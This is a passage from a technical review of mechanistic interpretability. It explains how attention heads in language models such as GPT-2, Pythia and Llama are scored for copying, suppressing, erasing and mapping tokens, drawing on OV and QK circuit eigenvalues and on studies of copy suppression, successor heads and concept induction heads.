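| $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ | 3, 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | 3, $-1$ | 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -6 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

In the second row, each token raises its own logit but raises the other token's more. The ranking within each column shows that the head swaps the tokens, even though the diagonal entries are positive. Adding a constant to a whole column doesn't change the ranking, so the ranking doesn't need the correction for softmax.

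McDougall and colleagues used such a ranking for a head that does the opposite of copying, checking whether the diagonal entry was the most negative in its column. They replaced $W_E$ with the effective embedding described earlier. The effective embedding can also replace $W_E$ in the eigenvalue score, since both are 768 by 50,257 matrices.

Requiring the copied token to rank first can be too strict a test. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) studied small attention-only diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. On a random sample of 26 tokens, the OV map of one induction head had a clear diagonal. Over the full vocabulary, the copied token ranked first for only about one in five source tokens. These results are compatible because a token has 25 competitors in the sample and about 50,000 in the full vocabulary. One in five is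 still thousands of times better than chance. The model has several induction heads whose outputs add up, so no single head needs to rank the right token first.

Copying may also fail on tokens that hardly matter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines a model with a single attention head that attends more to larger numbers. The OV circuit copies by the strict ranking, except for input tokens up to 5. (The paper compares entries within a row because it writes vectors as rows.) Since the head mostly attends to large numbers, these failures have little effect, which a score computed from the OV circuit alone cannot reflect.

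Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced a more behavioural test for heads in GPT-2 small that they called name movers. These heads help the model complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by attending to that name and copying it. The test, as *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes it, takes a token's residual vector from a real prompt just after the first MLP, multiplies it by the head's OV matrix, and applies the final layer normalization and the unembedding. The copy score is the percentage of cases in which that token is among the five with the highest logits. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the same score to check whether name-mover heads keep copying names as training continues.

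The copy score has the advantage of using vectors that the model actually produces, and it tests only the tokens of interest. A head that copies names but does something unrelated with other words could have a high copy score and a mediocre eigenvalue score. A head may also raise nearly every token's own logit a little, and so have high eigenvalue positivity, but have a low copy score because other tokens fill the top five places. The copy score is more relevant to claims about a particular task, while eigenvalue positivity is better for a first pass over all of a model's heads, before anyone knows which tokens to test.

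Changing the copy score's target lets it test for other behaviors. For example, checking for "4" when the input is "3" detects heads that output the next item in a sequence.

### What eigenvalues of a QK matrix mean

With $W_{OV}$, it makes sense to ask whether the output resembles the input. $W_{QK}$ is a bilinear form, so its output is just a number. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $W_{QK}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

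$$
v^T W_{QK}\, v = \lambda\, v^T v,
$$

so a positive eigenvalue means that $v$ gets a positive score when it is both the destination and the source. This indicates matching only if the two sides represent the same things in the same way.

An idealized induction head shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream holds information about the current token, and the second holds the same information about the previous token. The head compares the destination's first coordinate with the source's second, and the previous-token head copies the first coordinate of one token into the second coordinate of the next:

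$$
W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Both eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are zero, although matching is all the head does. The product has an eigenvalue of 1 because it compares current-token information with current-token information. This is why Elhage and colleagues tested the whole token-to-token term rather than $W_{QK}$ alone.

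*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses two other measures of the same connection. The first is the strength of the diagonal entries of $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$. The second is the cosine similarity between the best-matching pair of directions, one from the subspace that the later head reads and one from the subspace that the earlier head writes to. The second measure has no sign, so it would give the same value for a head that attends to matching tokens and one that avoids them. It can show that two heads are connected, but telling what the connection does requires the eigenvalues or the diagonal.

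Even when both sides refer to tokens, self-scores alone don't determine attention, because the softmax compares scores across sources. Adding a constant to a row of the expanded QK circuit changes the trace, and therefore the eigenvalues, but not the attention pattern. One should therefore subtract row means, just as one subtracts column means from an OV circuit.

### Two readings of negative QK eigenvalues

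*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses eigenvalue positivity to interpret a one-layer model with two heads. The task is a simplified version of the one with John and Mary. The input is a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a second marker, where the model must output the name that occurred only once. The vocabulary has six names and the two markers, the residual stream has 8 dimensions and each head has 4. The model solves all 60 possible sequences.

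The statistic seems to work much as intended on the output side. The first head's OV eigenvalues are consistent with copying names. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are real and positive, and half are complex with negative real parts. Adhikari also projected the heads' outputs onto the directions of the two names. The first head raised both names, while the second mainly favoured the correct name over the incorrect one.

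The interpretation of the QK circuits is more doubtful. The first head's main eigenvalues are about $-5.2$ and $2.3 \pm 1.6i$, which gives

$$
\frac{-5.2 + 2.3 + 2.3}{5.2 + 2.8 + 2.8} \approx -0.06.
$$

The second head has an eigenvalue of about $-17.5$ and a score of $-0.65$. Adhikari interprets the negative eigenvalues as mechanisms that stop a head from attending to certain tokens, and calls the second head's attention inhibitory overall.

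However, the model makes its prediction only at the second marker. In a one-layer model, attention from other positions can't affect that prediction, so only the row of the expanded QK circuit where the marker is the destination affects the answer. The eigenvalues depend on all eight rows, so a large negative eigenvalue may reflect attention scores from names to other names, which don't affect the answer.

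The expanded circuit also leaves out position, which both heads rely on. When Adhikari gave all the names the same averaged embedding, the first head's attention pattern stayed the same, so the identity of the names can't have guided it. Reading the marker's row together with the position terms would show more directly which tokens these heads avoid.

Migliarini's *The Self-Hating Attention Head* studies a head in the second layer of GPT-2 small that attends from a word to others of the same kind but not to the word itself. For example, "red" attends to "green" and "blue" but not to "red" or "Red". Replacing the position embeddings or the first attention layer's output with averages had almost no effect on this behaviour, so Migliarini could use the same vector for each token as both destination and source: the token's embedding plus the output of the first MLP.

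Only the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$ affects a vector's score with itself, so Migliarini examined the eigenvalues of that part. This is a better choice than the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$. If the matrix from the earlier counterexample were a QK circuit, the first token would have a score of $-1$ with itself, even though the matrix's eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive. Its symmetric part has eigenvalues of about 5.04 and $-2.04$, and the negative one shows that some vectors score negatively with themselves.

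If the symmetric part has eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors $p_k$, the self-score is

$$
x^T W_{QK}\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (p_k^T x)^2.
$$

Migliarini multiplied the negative eigenvalues by 1.1, 0 and $-0.5$ in turn. As the factor fell, tokens' scores with themselves rose, and words of the same kind continued to score highly with each other. The formula guarantees the first result for any head, because lowering the factor on a negative term can't lower the sum. That result is therefore not strong evidence that negative eigenvalues cause this head's unusual behaviour. To show that they do, one would need to find that tokens lie further along the negative directions in this head than in others, which have just as many such directions.

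### Beyond small models

There is little evidence that the copying score works in large models. The most complete published calculation appears to be for GPT-2 small, in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. It scores all 144 heads twice, once on $W_{OV}$ and once on the expanded circuit. The two sets of scores are highly correlated, with a few outliers that the notebook doesn't explain. It calls the formula a bit of a hack that seems to work well in practice.

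We should expect the two scores to disagree somewhat. The nonzero eigenvalues of the expanded circuit are those of $W_{OV} (W_E W_U)$, so the scores must agree if $W_E W_U$ is a positive multiple of the identity, but otherwise they can differ widely. If $W_{OV}$ were the matrix from the counterexample and $W_E W_U$ stretched the first coordinate by a factor of 5, the eigenvalues would change from 1 and 2 to about $-0.5 \pm 3.1i$, and the score from 1 to $-0.16$. The expanded score is easier to interpret in terms of tokens, but in GPT-2 it depends on the raw embedding, which the model doesn't need after the first MLP.

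Small models trained on artificial tasks provide a little more support. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), the OV circuits of the second-layer heads look like negative identity matrices when plotted, and the eigenvalue score also classifies these heads as negative copiers. But a matrix that close to the identity or its negative is the easiest case for any of these measures.

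More recent work on larger models has tended to describe what a head matches and moves in terms of features instead of tokens. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examines an induction head that responds to rhyme. In one example, the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and the match depends partly on a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line. A score based on identical tokens would be low for such a head, even though the head does something very close to copying.

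## Heads that suppress the tokens they attend to

A head with large negative OV eigenvalues writes the opposite of part of what it reads. Elhage and colleagues noticed such heads attending mainly to the present token, and suggested that they delete information. Far more components write to the residual stream than it has dimensions, so clearing out vectors that no later layer needs could help. A head with the same eigenvalues could instead attend to an earlier token and make the model less likely to repeat it.

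### Erasing a token or lowering its logit

Let $v$ be an eigenvector of $W_{OV}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. If the source contains $c\,v$ and the head attends to it with weight $a$, the head adds $a \lambda c\, v$ to the destination. When the source and the destination are the same token, the amount of $v$ there changes from $c$ to

$$
(1 + a\lambda)\, c.
$$

So an $a\lambda$ of $-1$ erases $v$, $-0.5$ halves it, and $-2$ reverses it. When the source is another token, the destination keeps its own content and receives a negative copy of the source's content.

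Suppose a text has two tokens, "cat" with residual vector $(1, 0)$ and "dog" with $(0, 1)$, and the two coordinates are also the logits of "cat" and "dog". Let $W_{OV}$ be the negative identity matrix, and let "dog" be the destination token.

| "dog" attends fully to | Head adds | "dog" vector afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| itself | $(0, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| "cat" | $(-1, 0)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |

In the first row, later layers can no longer recover the fact that the token was "dog". In the second row, they still can, but the model is less likely to predict "cat". Eigenvalue positivity is $-1$ in both cases because the OV matrix is the same, so we can determine which effect the head has only by looking at the QK circuit.

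The two effects can also overlap. In the first row, the logit of "dog" falls as well, because the example uses the same coordinates to store a token and to predict it. GPT-2 similarly shares weights between its embedding and unembedding.

### An example of erasure

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer. They tracked how much of a head's output $b$ was still present in a later residual vector $x$ with the ratio

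$$
\frac{x^T b}{\|b\|^2},
$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it is left. For head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero), the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2, which cut it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the output. In a quarter of cases they removed more than 112%, which reversed it slightly.

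To check that the six heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the vectors the six heads used to compute their values. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91.

Erasure can mislead anyone who multiplies a head's output by $W_U$ to see which tokens it favours. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom". Head 0.2 appears to favour "bottom" over "top" just as much when its input comes from unrelated text as when it comes from this prompt, so it isn't using the prompt. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contributions. By the same measure, the erasing heads would seem to suppress "bottom", although they are only removing part of head 0.2's output that had little to do with the prediction.

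Negative contributions to the predicted token's logit may be common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up these contributions in eighteen models and found that their total was typically seven times the net contribution in the token's favour. Oskin attributes most of the negative total to maintaining the residual stream rather than to rival predictions. A negative contribution to a token's logit is therefore weak evidence that a head's role is to suppress that token.

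### Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small

The best-understood suppression head is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues call its behaviour copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence, and its output lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, so the model predicts "war".

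The output-side test uses the expanded OV circuit with the effective embedding. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the 10 that fall most when the head attends to it. For 98.86%, it is among the 5% that fall most. The exceptions are mostly function words such as "of", "that" and "their".

The results were similar on real text. When the attention weight between two tokens was above 10%, the source token was among the 10 most suppressed tokens 78.24% of the time. When it was in the top 10 but not first, the most suppressed token was usually a closely related word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

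The query-key test used the unembedding of a predicted token as the query and the effective embedding of a possible source token as the key. In 95.72% of rows in the resulting matrix, the largest entry was on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same, so the head tends to attend most to the token the model is predicting.

Another possible explanation is that head 10.7 attends to earlier copies of the current token. GPT-2 uses the same weights to embed and unembed tokens, so the unembedding of "love" is also its raw embedding. The query could therefore represent "love" as the current token rather than as the model's prediction.

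This is why McDougall and colleagues also ran the test with effective embeddings on both sides, where a head that matches identical tokens should do well. Head 3.0, which attends to duplicates of the current token, did better on this version, but head 10.7 did much worse. This is good evidence that head 10.7 responds to predictions, at least when its inputs are this simple.

### Removing everything except copy suppression

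Matrices can show what a head would do with idealised inputs, but not how much of its work on real text follows the same pattern. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from head 10.7's output and checked how far the model's predictions changed. They considered only the head's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on prediction loss. They applied two restrictions:

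- The OV restriction splits the head's output into one vector per source, projects each vector onto the unembedding of its source token, and keeps it only if it lowers that token's logit.
- The QK restriction keeps the outputs from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly just before the head, and replaces the rest with averages.

They measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $D_{\text{restricted}}$ is the average change under a restriction and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the change when an average replaces the head's entire output, the share of the effect preserved is

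$$
1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}.
$$

| Restriction | Effect preserved |
|---|---|
| OV only | 81.1% |
| QK only | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Applied separately, the restrictions lose 18.9% and 4.8%. The sum, 23.7%, is close to the 23.1% lost when both apply, so the restrictions seem to remove mostly different things. Part of the OV loss probably comes from related tokens, since projecting onto "prisons" discards some of the suppression of "prison".

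A score of 76.9% doesn't by itself identify a copy-suppression head, because the same restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though head 10.7 scored highest. The restricted head kept 82% of the original's average benefit to prediction loss, but only 45% of its effect when measured by the size of every change in loss, whether helpful or harmful. Head 10.7 worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them, and copy suppression describes its largest effects better than its many small ones.

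### When the head activates

The 95.2% for the QK restriction shows that the important sources are usually tokens the model is predicting. It doesn't establish that the predictions cause the head to attend to those tokens, because the restriction uses the predictions only to select sources and keeps the head's original attention weights for them.

A stricter test recomputed each attention score using only the part of the destination's residual vector that points along the source token's unembedding. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. Including the unembeddings of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each vocabulary token raised this to 61%.

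The keys are also more complex than the idealised setting assumes. McDougall and colleagues took the texts where head 10.7 helped most and looked at the tokens it attended to most, which had an average attention weight of 0.21. When the researchers kept only the part of the key input along the token's effective embedding, the median weight fell by 0.09.

The part of the residual vector perpendicular to the unembedding also matters for the query, and nobody yet knows what it represents. Failures of the simplified queries often involved capitalised words, which the real head suppresses more than its simplified version does. The paper does not explain when the head activates or how strongly.

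According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the post that accompanied the paper, the researchers had long believed that the unembedding was the main query input, and all their experiments had supported this until they tried removing everything else from the query. A clear diagonal in an expanded QK circuit shows that a match can produce a high score, but other parts of the input may contribute just as much in practice.

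### Negative name movers and anti-induction heads

On the task with John and Mary, Wang and colleagues had already found heads, including 10.7, that lowered the logit of the correct name, and called them negative name movers. Copy suppression explains this seemingly odd behavior. The name movers predict "Mary", and "Mary" appears earlier in the text, so head 10.7 attends to it and lowers its logit. This isn't enough to change the model's top prediction.

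Olsson and colleagues had also described heads that do the reverse of induction, and McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads. In a text of the form "Barack Obama ... Barack", such a head attends to "Obama" and makes it less likely to come next. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several models on how much they suppress names and how much they suppress the continuation of repeated random tokens. Among heads that did both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 had the highest score in GPT-2 small on both. Random tokens have nothing to do with names or grammar, so one general rule probably explains both behaviours.

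### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain why removing a head can do less damage than expected. Suppose the name movers raise the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by 3 and the suppression heads lower it by 1.5, for a total of 1.5. If removing the name movers also weakens the suppression to 0.5, the total falls to $-0.5$, a loss of 2 instead of 3. This partial compensation is called self-repair.

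McDougall and colleagues removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small and measured how the direct contribution of every later head changed. The two suppression heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total compensation for the loss. Both heads normally attend much more to the correct name than to the other one, but replacing the name movers' outputs with those from prompts with unrelated names nearly eliminated this preference.

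Much of the remaining compensation comes from backup heads, which copy names but attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and raise its logit. Unlike the suppression heads, they hardly respond to the unembedding direction, so it is still unclear what they detect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. It came partly from the final normalization, whose divisor changes when a head's output is removed, and partly from a few MLP neurons that erase less when there is less to erase. The 39% figure is therefore specific to one task in one model, and removing a head does not reliably measure how much it contributes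 in an intact model.

### Suppression in larger models

The query-key test for head 10.7 also works in GPT-2 Medium, where the two heads it identified most clearly were among the three that suppressed the correct name most. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding weights. In Llama models they kept finding heads with mostly negative OV eigenvalues, but no other head fitted the unembedding directions as cleanly as head 10.7. Without evidence from the QK circuit, the heads with negative eigenvalues could equally well be erasure heads.

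More recent studies of larger models usually start from behaviour rather than weights. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested every head in Llama 3 8B Instruct, more than 1,000 in total, on prompts that forbid a word. Most heads had almost no effect on whether the model produced the word, but a few raised or lowered its logit by as much as 4.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) looked for heads in Gemma 3 12B that help suppress the original answer when a question is negated. Restoring the outputs of five such heads to their values without the negation moved the model's preference 21.4% of the way back towards the original answer, compared with 2.1% for random heads. The contrast was weaker in the smaller Gemma 3 4B, at 29.5% compared with 12.0% for random heads.

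For one head in the larger model, they restored only the part of its output that came from the answer's own tokens. The original answer's probability rose by about 14% in relative terms, and the alternative's fell slightly. This comes closer to showing that a head suppresses a token it attends to, but it doesn't explain why the head attends there. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), by contrast, found that middle attention layers mainly promote the negated concept and only weakly suppress the original one, so negation doesn't seem to depend mainly on suppression heads.

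Suppression is easier to see when a model has to list several answers without repeating any. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. At each step, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including those already given. From layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered their logits, and the MLPs strengthened the effect. Copy suppression follows the same order, with promotion before suppression. But the models recall these answers from their weights as well as seeing them in the text, and Yan and Jia measured whole attention layers, so they did not show that any one head works like head 10.7.

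### Why models learn to suppress

Researchers disagree about whether suppression heads help models give true answers. Given the prompt "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", a model can repeat the falsehood or recall the fact. Ortu and colleagues found that strengthening certain heads, including head 10.7, made the model recall the fact more often, and suggested that these heads suppress false answers.

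Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of these results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. When they put true statements in the prompts instead of false ones, the same heads suppressed the correct answer. The heads seem to suppress copying in general, which favours the truth only when the statement in the prompt is false. The heads' effects also varied between subjects, more so in the larger model, so this explanation may not fit every kind of text equally well.

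McDougall and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why a model would suppress its own predictions. The first is that suppression reduces overconfidence. Raising a token's probability from 0.98 to 0.99 reduces the loss by only about 0.01 if the token is correct. If it is wrong, the loss rises by about 0.69, because the probability left for all the other tokens is halved. The increase therefore lowers the expected loss only if the token is correct more than about 98.6% of the time. Head 10.7 does reduce the model's overconfidence, but that could be a side effect.

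Another explanation is that later heads learn to correct early layers, which copy too readily because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. A third applies only to models that use the same weights for embedding and unembedding, which can make a model predict its current token again. Shared weights can't fully explain copy suppression, because Pythia models don't share them and still show some of it.

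Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, provide some evidence for the second explanation. They followed three Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters through training on the task with John and Mary. Early on, all three preferred the name that occurred twice, which is the wrong answer. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 32%, even as the model improved at predicting ordinary text.

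Heads that copied the repeated name were partly responsible, since replacing their outputs with averages shifted the preference towards the correct name. The head that would later suppress the repeated name was barely active at the low point, giving less than 1% of its attention to the name's second occurrence. A thousand training steps later, it gave 85%. Dahiya and Blondin put this head's fully trained weights into early versions of the three models, and this change alone closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the final preference.

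Copying therefore came before suppression, as the second explanation predicts, though Dahiya and Blondin caution that they don't know why. It is also unclear whether these heads are copy suppressors in the same sense as head 10.7. In the finished models, the heads still attend to the repeated name even though the model now predicts the other one, so they may be responding to repetition instead of the model's prediction. Transplanting all four of a head's weight matrices at once can't settle this, and replacing only the query and key matrices would be more informative.

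Suppression can also arise where there is no earlier copying to correct. In the small models of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head, so it does not receive that head's output. It seems to make small adjustments to what the copying head writes, which fits the first explanation better than the second.

In other tasks, repetition is against the rules. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a model that solves Sudoku puzzles, in which a digit may appear only once in each row, column and box. Some of its heads each specialise in a single row, column or box. When a digit is already in a head's column, the head lowers that digit's logit for every cell in the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns.

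## Output-value maps that turn one token into another

A head can treat tokens in a perfectly regular way without copying or suppressing them. Suppose a vocabulary consists of the seven days of the week, and full attention to any day raises the next day's logit by 1 and changes no other logit. The expanded OV circuit $M$ is then a cyclic shift:

$$
M e_{\text{Mon}} = e_{\text{Tue}}, \quad M e_{\text{Tue}} = e_{\text{Wed}}, \quad \dots, \quad M e_{\text{Sun}} = e_{\text{Mon}},
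$$

where $e_{\text{Mon}}$ has a 1 in Monday's row and zeros elsewhere. Seven shifts bring every day back to itself, so $M^7 = I$ and every eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda^7 = 1$. *Discovering Transforms* (2018), a tutorial on matrices of this kind, proves that all seven solutions occur:

$$
\lambda_k = e^{2\pi i k/7}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 6.
$$

These numbers are evenly spaced around the unit circle, so they sum to 0. Their absolute values sum to 7, so eigenvalue positivity is $0/7 = 0$, about the score of a random head. Subtracting column means, as recommended earlier, removes the eigenvalue 1 and changes the score to $-1/6$, which would suggest weak suppression.

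Relations between two different sets of tokens are even harder to see. If a head turns "France" into "Paris" and does nothing with "Paris", its matrix on those two tokens is

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},
$$

and both eigenvalues are 0. To find such a head, one has to choose a relation first and then look up the entries of $M$ that correspond to it.

### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that map an item in an ordered sequence to the next one. They used eight sequences, which were numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. For each token, they took its column in the expanded OV circuit, with the effective embedding (the first MLP's output) in place of $W_E$, and checked whether the next item had the highest logit of any token in the sequence.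 They called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. The test ignores tokens outside the sequence, so a head could pass on "Monday" while raising the logit of an unrelated word more than that of "Tuesday".

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They then studied the highest-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B to find out how one matrix can handle so many sequences. They proposed that the output of the first MLP is roughly a sum of two vectors, one for a token's place in its sequence and one for the sequence itself. A linear map could then advance the place without changing the sequence.

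To test this, they trained a projection that extracts the place and combined it with the sequence part of other tokens. The place of "III" combined with the sequence of "January" gave "March", although the projection was not trained on Roman numerals. The main failures were I, V and X, which the model treated as the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet. The successor head also sometimes produced the wrong next item from these constructed vectors, so the projection probably misses something that the head uses.

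Gould and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned features, on the first MLP's outputs. They found ten features that correspond roughly to the last digit of a token's place in an ordered series, such as the months. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32", "February" and "second". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head favour "eighth".

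When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They worked much less well in the other direction, because the head is biased towards later items and the ten features don't capture that bias. The features also failed to steer days and letters, so there is still no feature-level explanation of how the head handles weekdays.

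On ordinary text, the head does more than produce the next item in a sequence. Gould and colleagues took 128 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average. About 38% of the head's reduction in loss came from cases of succession. The head also helped complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (".

The later paper *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) shows the importance of selecting heads by their weights. It instead selected heads that attend strongly from the latest item to itself, in three models with about a billion active parameters. It removed the top five heads in each model and measured how often the model still continued a sequence correctly.

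In OLMo 1B, removing the five chosen heads lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but all five were in the first layer, where even removing random heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average. In OLMoE, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, while removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 57.6. The study never checked whether the OV matrices of its chosen heads increment anything, so these results don't refute the 2023 findings. They do show that the expected attention pattern is a poor way to find the heads a model relies on for this task.

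### Scoring heads against many relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the approach from succession to 20 relations, in a method they call MAPS. The relations include country to capital, object to class (such as "apple" to "fruit"), verb to past tense and English to French. For a relation $R$ with a set $D_R$ of token pairs, a head's score is the share of pairs in which the target is among the $k$ tokens that the source raises most:

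$$
\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\, t \in \text{top}_k(M e_s) \,\big].
$$

Here the target competes with the whole vocabulary, unlike in the successor test. For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models because of their larger vocabularies. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with random heads. A head can therefore qualify for the country-to-capital relation while failing on most countries. Replacing $M$ with $-M$ tests whether a head suppresses the target instead.

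They applied the method to six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B, and checked its scores in two ways. First, they ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" to see whether each head's actual output favoured the target. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the method's scores and those measured from the heads' outputs was 0.85 for country to capital, whether or not the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt. For object to class, it was 0.74 without the rest of the prompt and 0.73 with it. The correlation was weaker for some relations. For finding a word's last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the other tokens, which suggests that what these heads do depends on context.

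In the other check, a causal one, Elhelo and Geva removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and measured accuracy on questions that depend on that relation. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads and also tested the models on control tasks that use other relations. The table gives some of the results for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
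|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Object to class | 78% | 39% | 68% | 90%, 87% |
| Year to next year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |

The scores clearly identify heads that matter for capitals. The evidence is weaker for comparatives, where performance on the control tasks also fell. In Llama-3.1, the drops were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded those in both comparisons. The experiment removed heads in groups of up to 150 in Pythia 12B, including any with a score above zero, so it doesn't show that a head just over the 15% threshold does much for the relation by itself.

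Many heads are also classified under several relations. The relations fall into four broad categories: knowledge, language, translation and algorithmic tasks such as copying. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads had relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. A label such as "capital head" may therefore describe only one of the relations a head implements.

Whether a head that can map one token to another actually does so depends on its QK circuit. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, describe a head that can turn "apple" into "fruit" but fails to attend to the right noun, and report that they saw such cases systematically. To fix this, they propose an architecture in which heads can use one another's attention weights. In a standard transformer, such a head would get a high MAPS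 score but contribute little.

### Heads that copy meanings

Some heads carry a word's meaning without its spelling. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) call these concept induction heads, and they call the heads that copy text exactly token induction heads. They found both kinds by testing behaviour rather than examining weights. They took a head's output on a prompt with a repeated passage and inserted it into a prompt where the first half of the passage had been replaced with other tokens.

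A token induction head raises the probability of the next token in a random sequence. To identify concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head raises the probability of the token after the next one. For example, the word "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and a head that carries the whole word should make "ax" more likely even before the model has produced "w". Heads that scored well on this measure tended to attend to the last token of a word, whereas token induction heads attended to the token they were about to copy. The concept and token induction scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in all four models tested.

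Replacing the heads' outputs with averages separated the two roles in Llama-2-7B. Without the top token induction heads, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens but could still translate words. Removing the concept induction heads instead damaged translation and left copying intact. With 32 token induction heads disabled, models asked to repeat a sentence began to paraphrase it. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, where disabling token induction heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the other models.

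The outputs of concept induction heads also seem largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 such heads from a prompt for translating a Spanish word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. A test of whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to would not detect this.

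In a follow-up, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, turned to the OV matrices themselves. They added up those of the top 80 concept induction heads in Llama-2-7B,

$$
L = \sum_{h} W_{OV}^h,
$$

and applied the sum to residual vectors of single words. They then tested analogies, for example whether $L x_{\text{Athens}} - L x_{\text{Greece}} + L x_{\text{China}}$ was closer to $L x_{\text{Beijing}}$ than to any other word in the task. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. A matrix built from token induction heads did better on changes of form, such as "code" to "coding".

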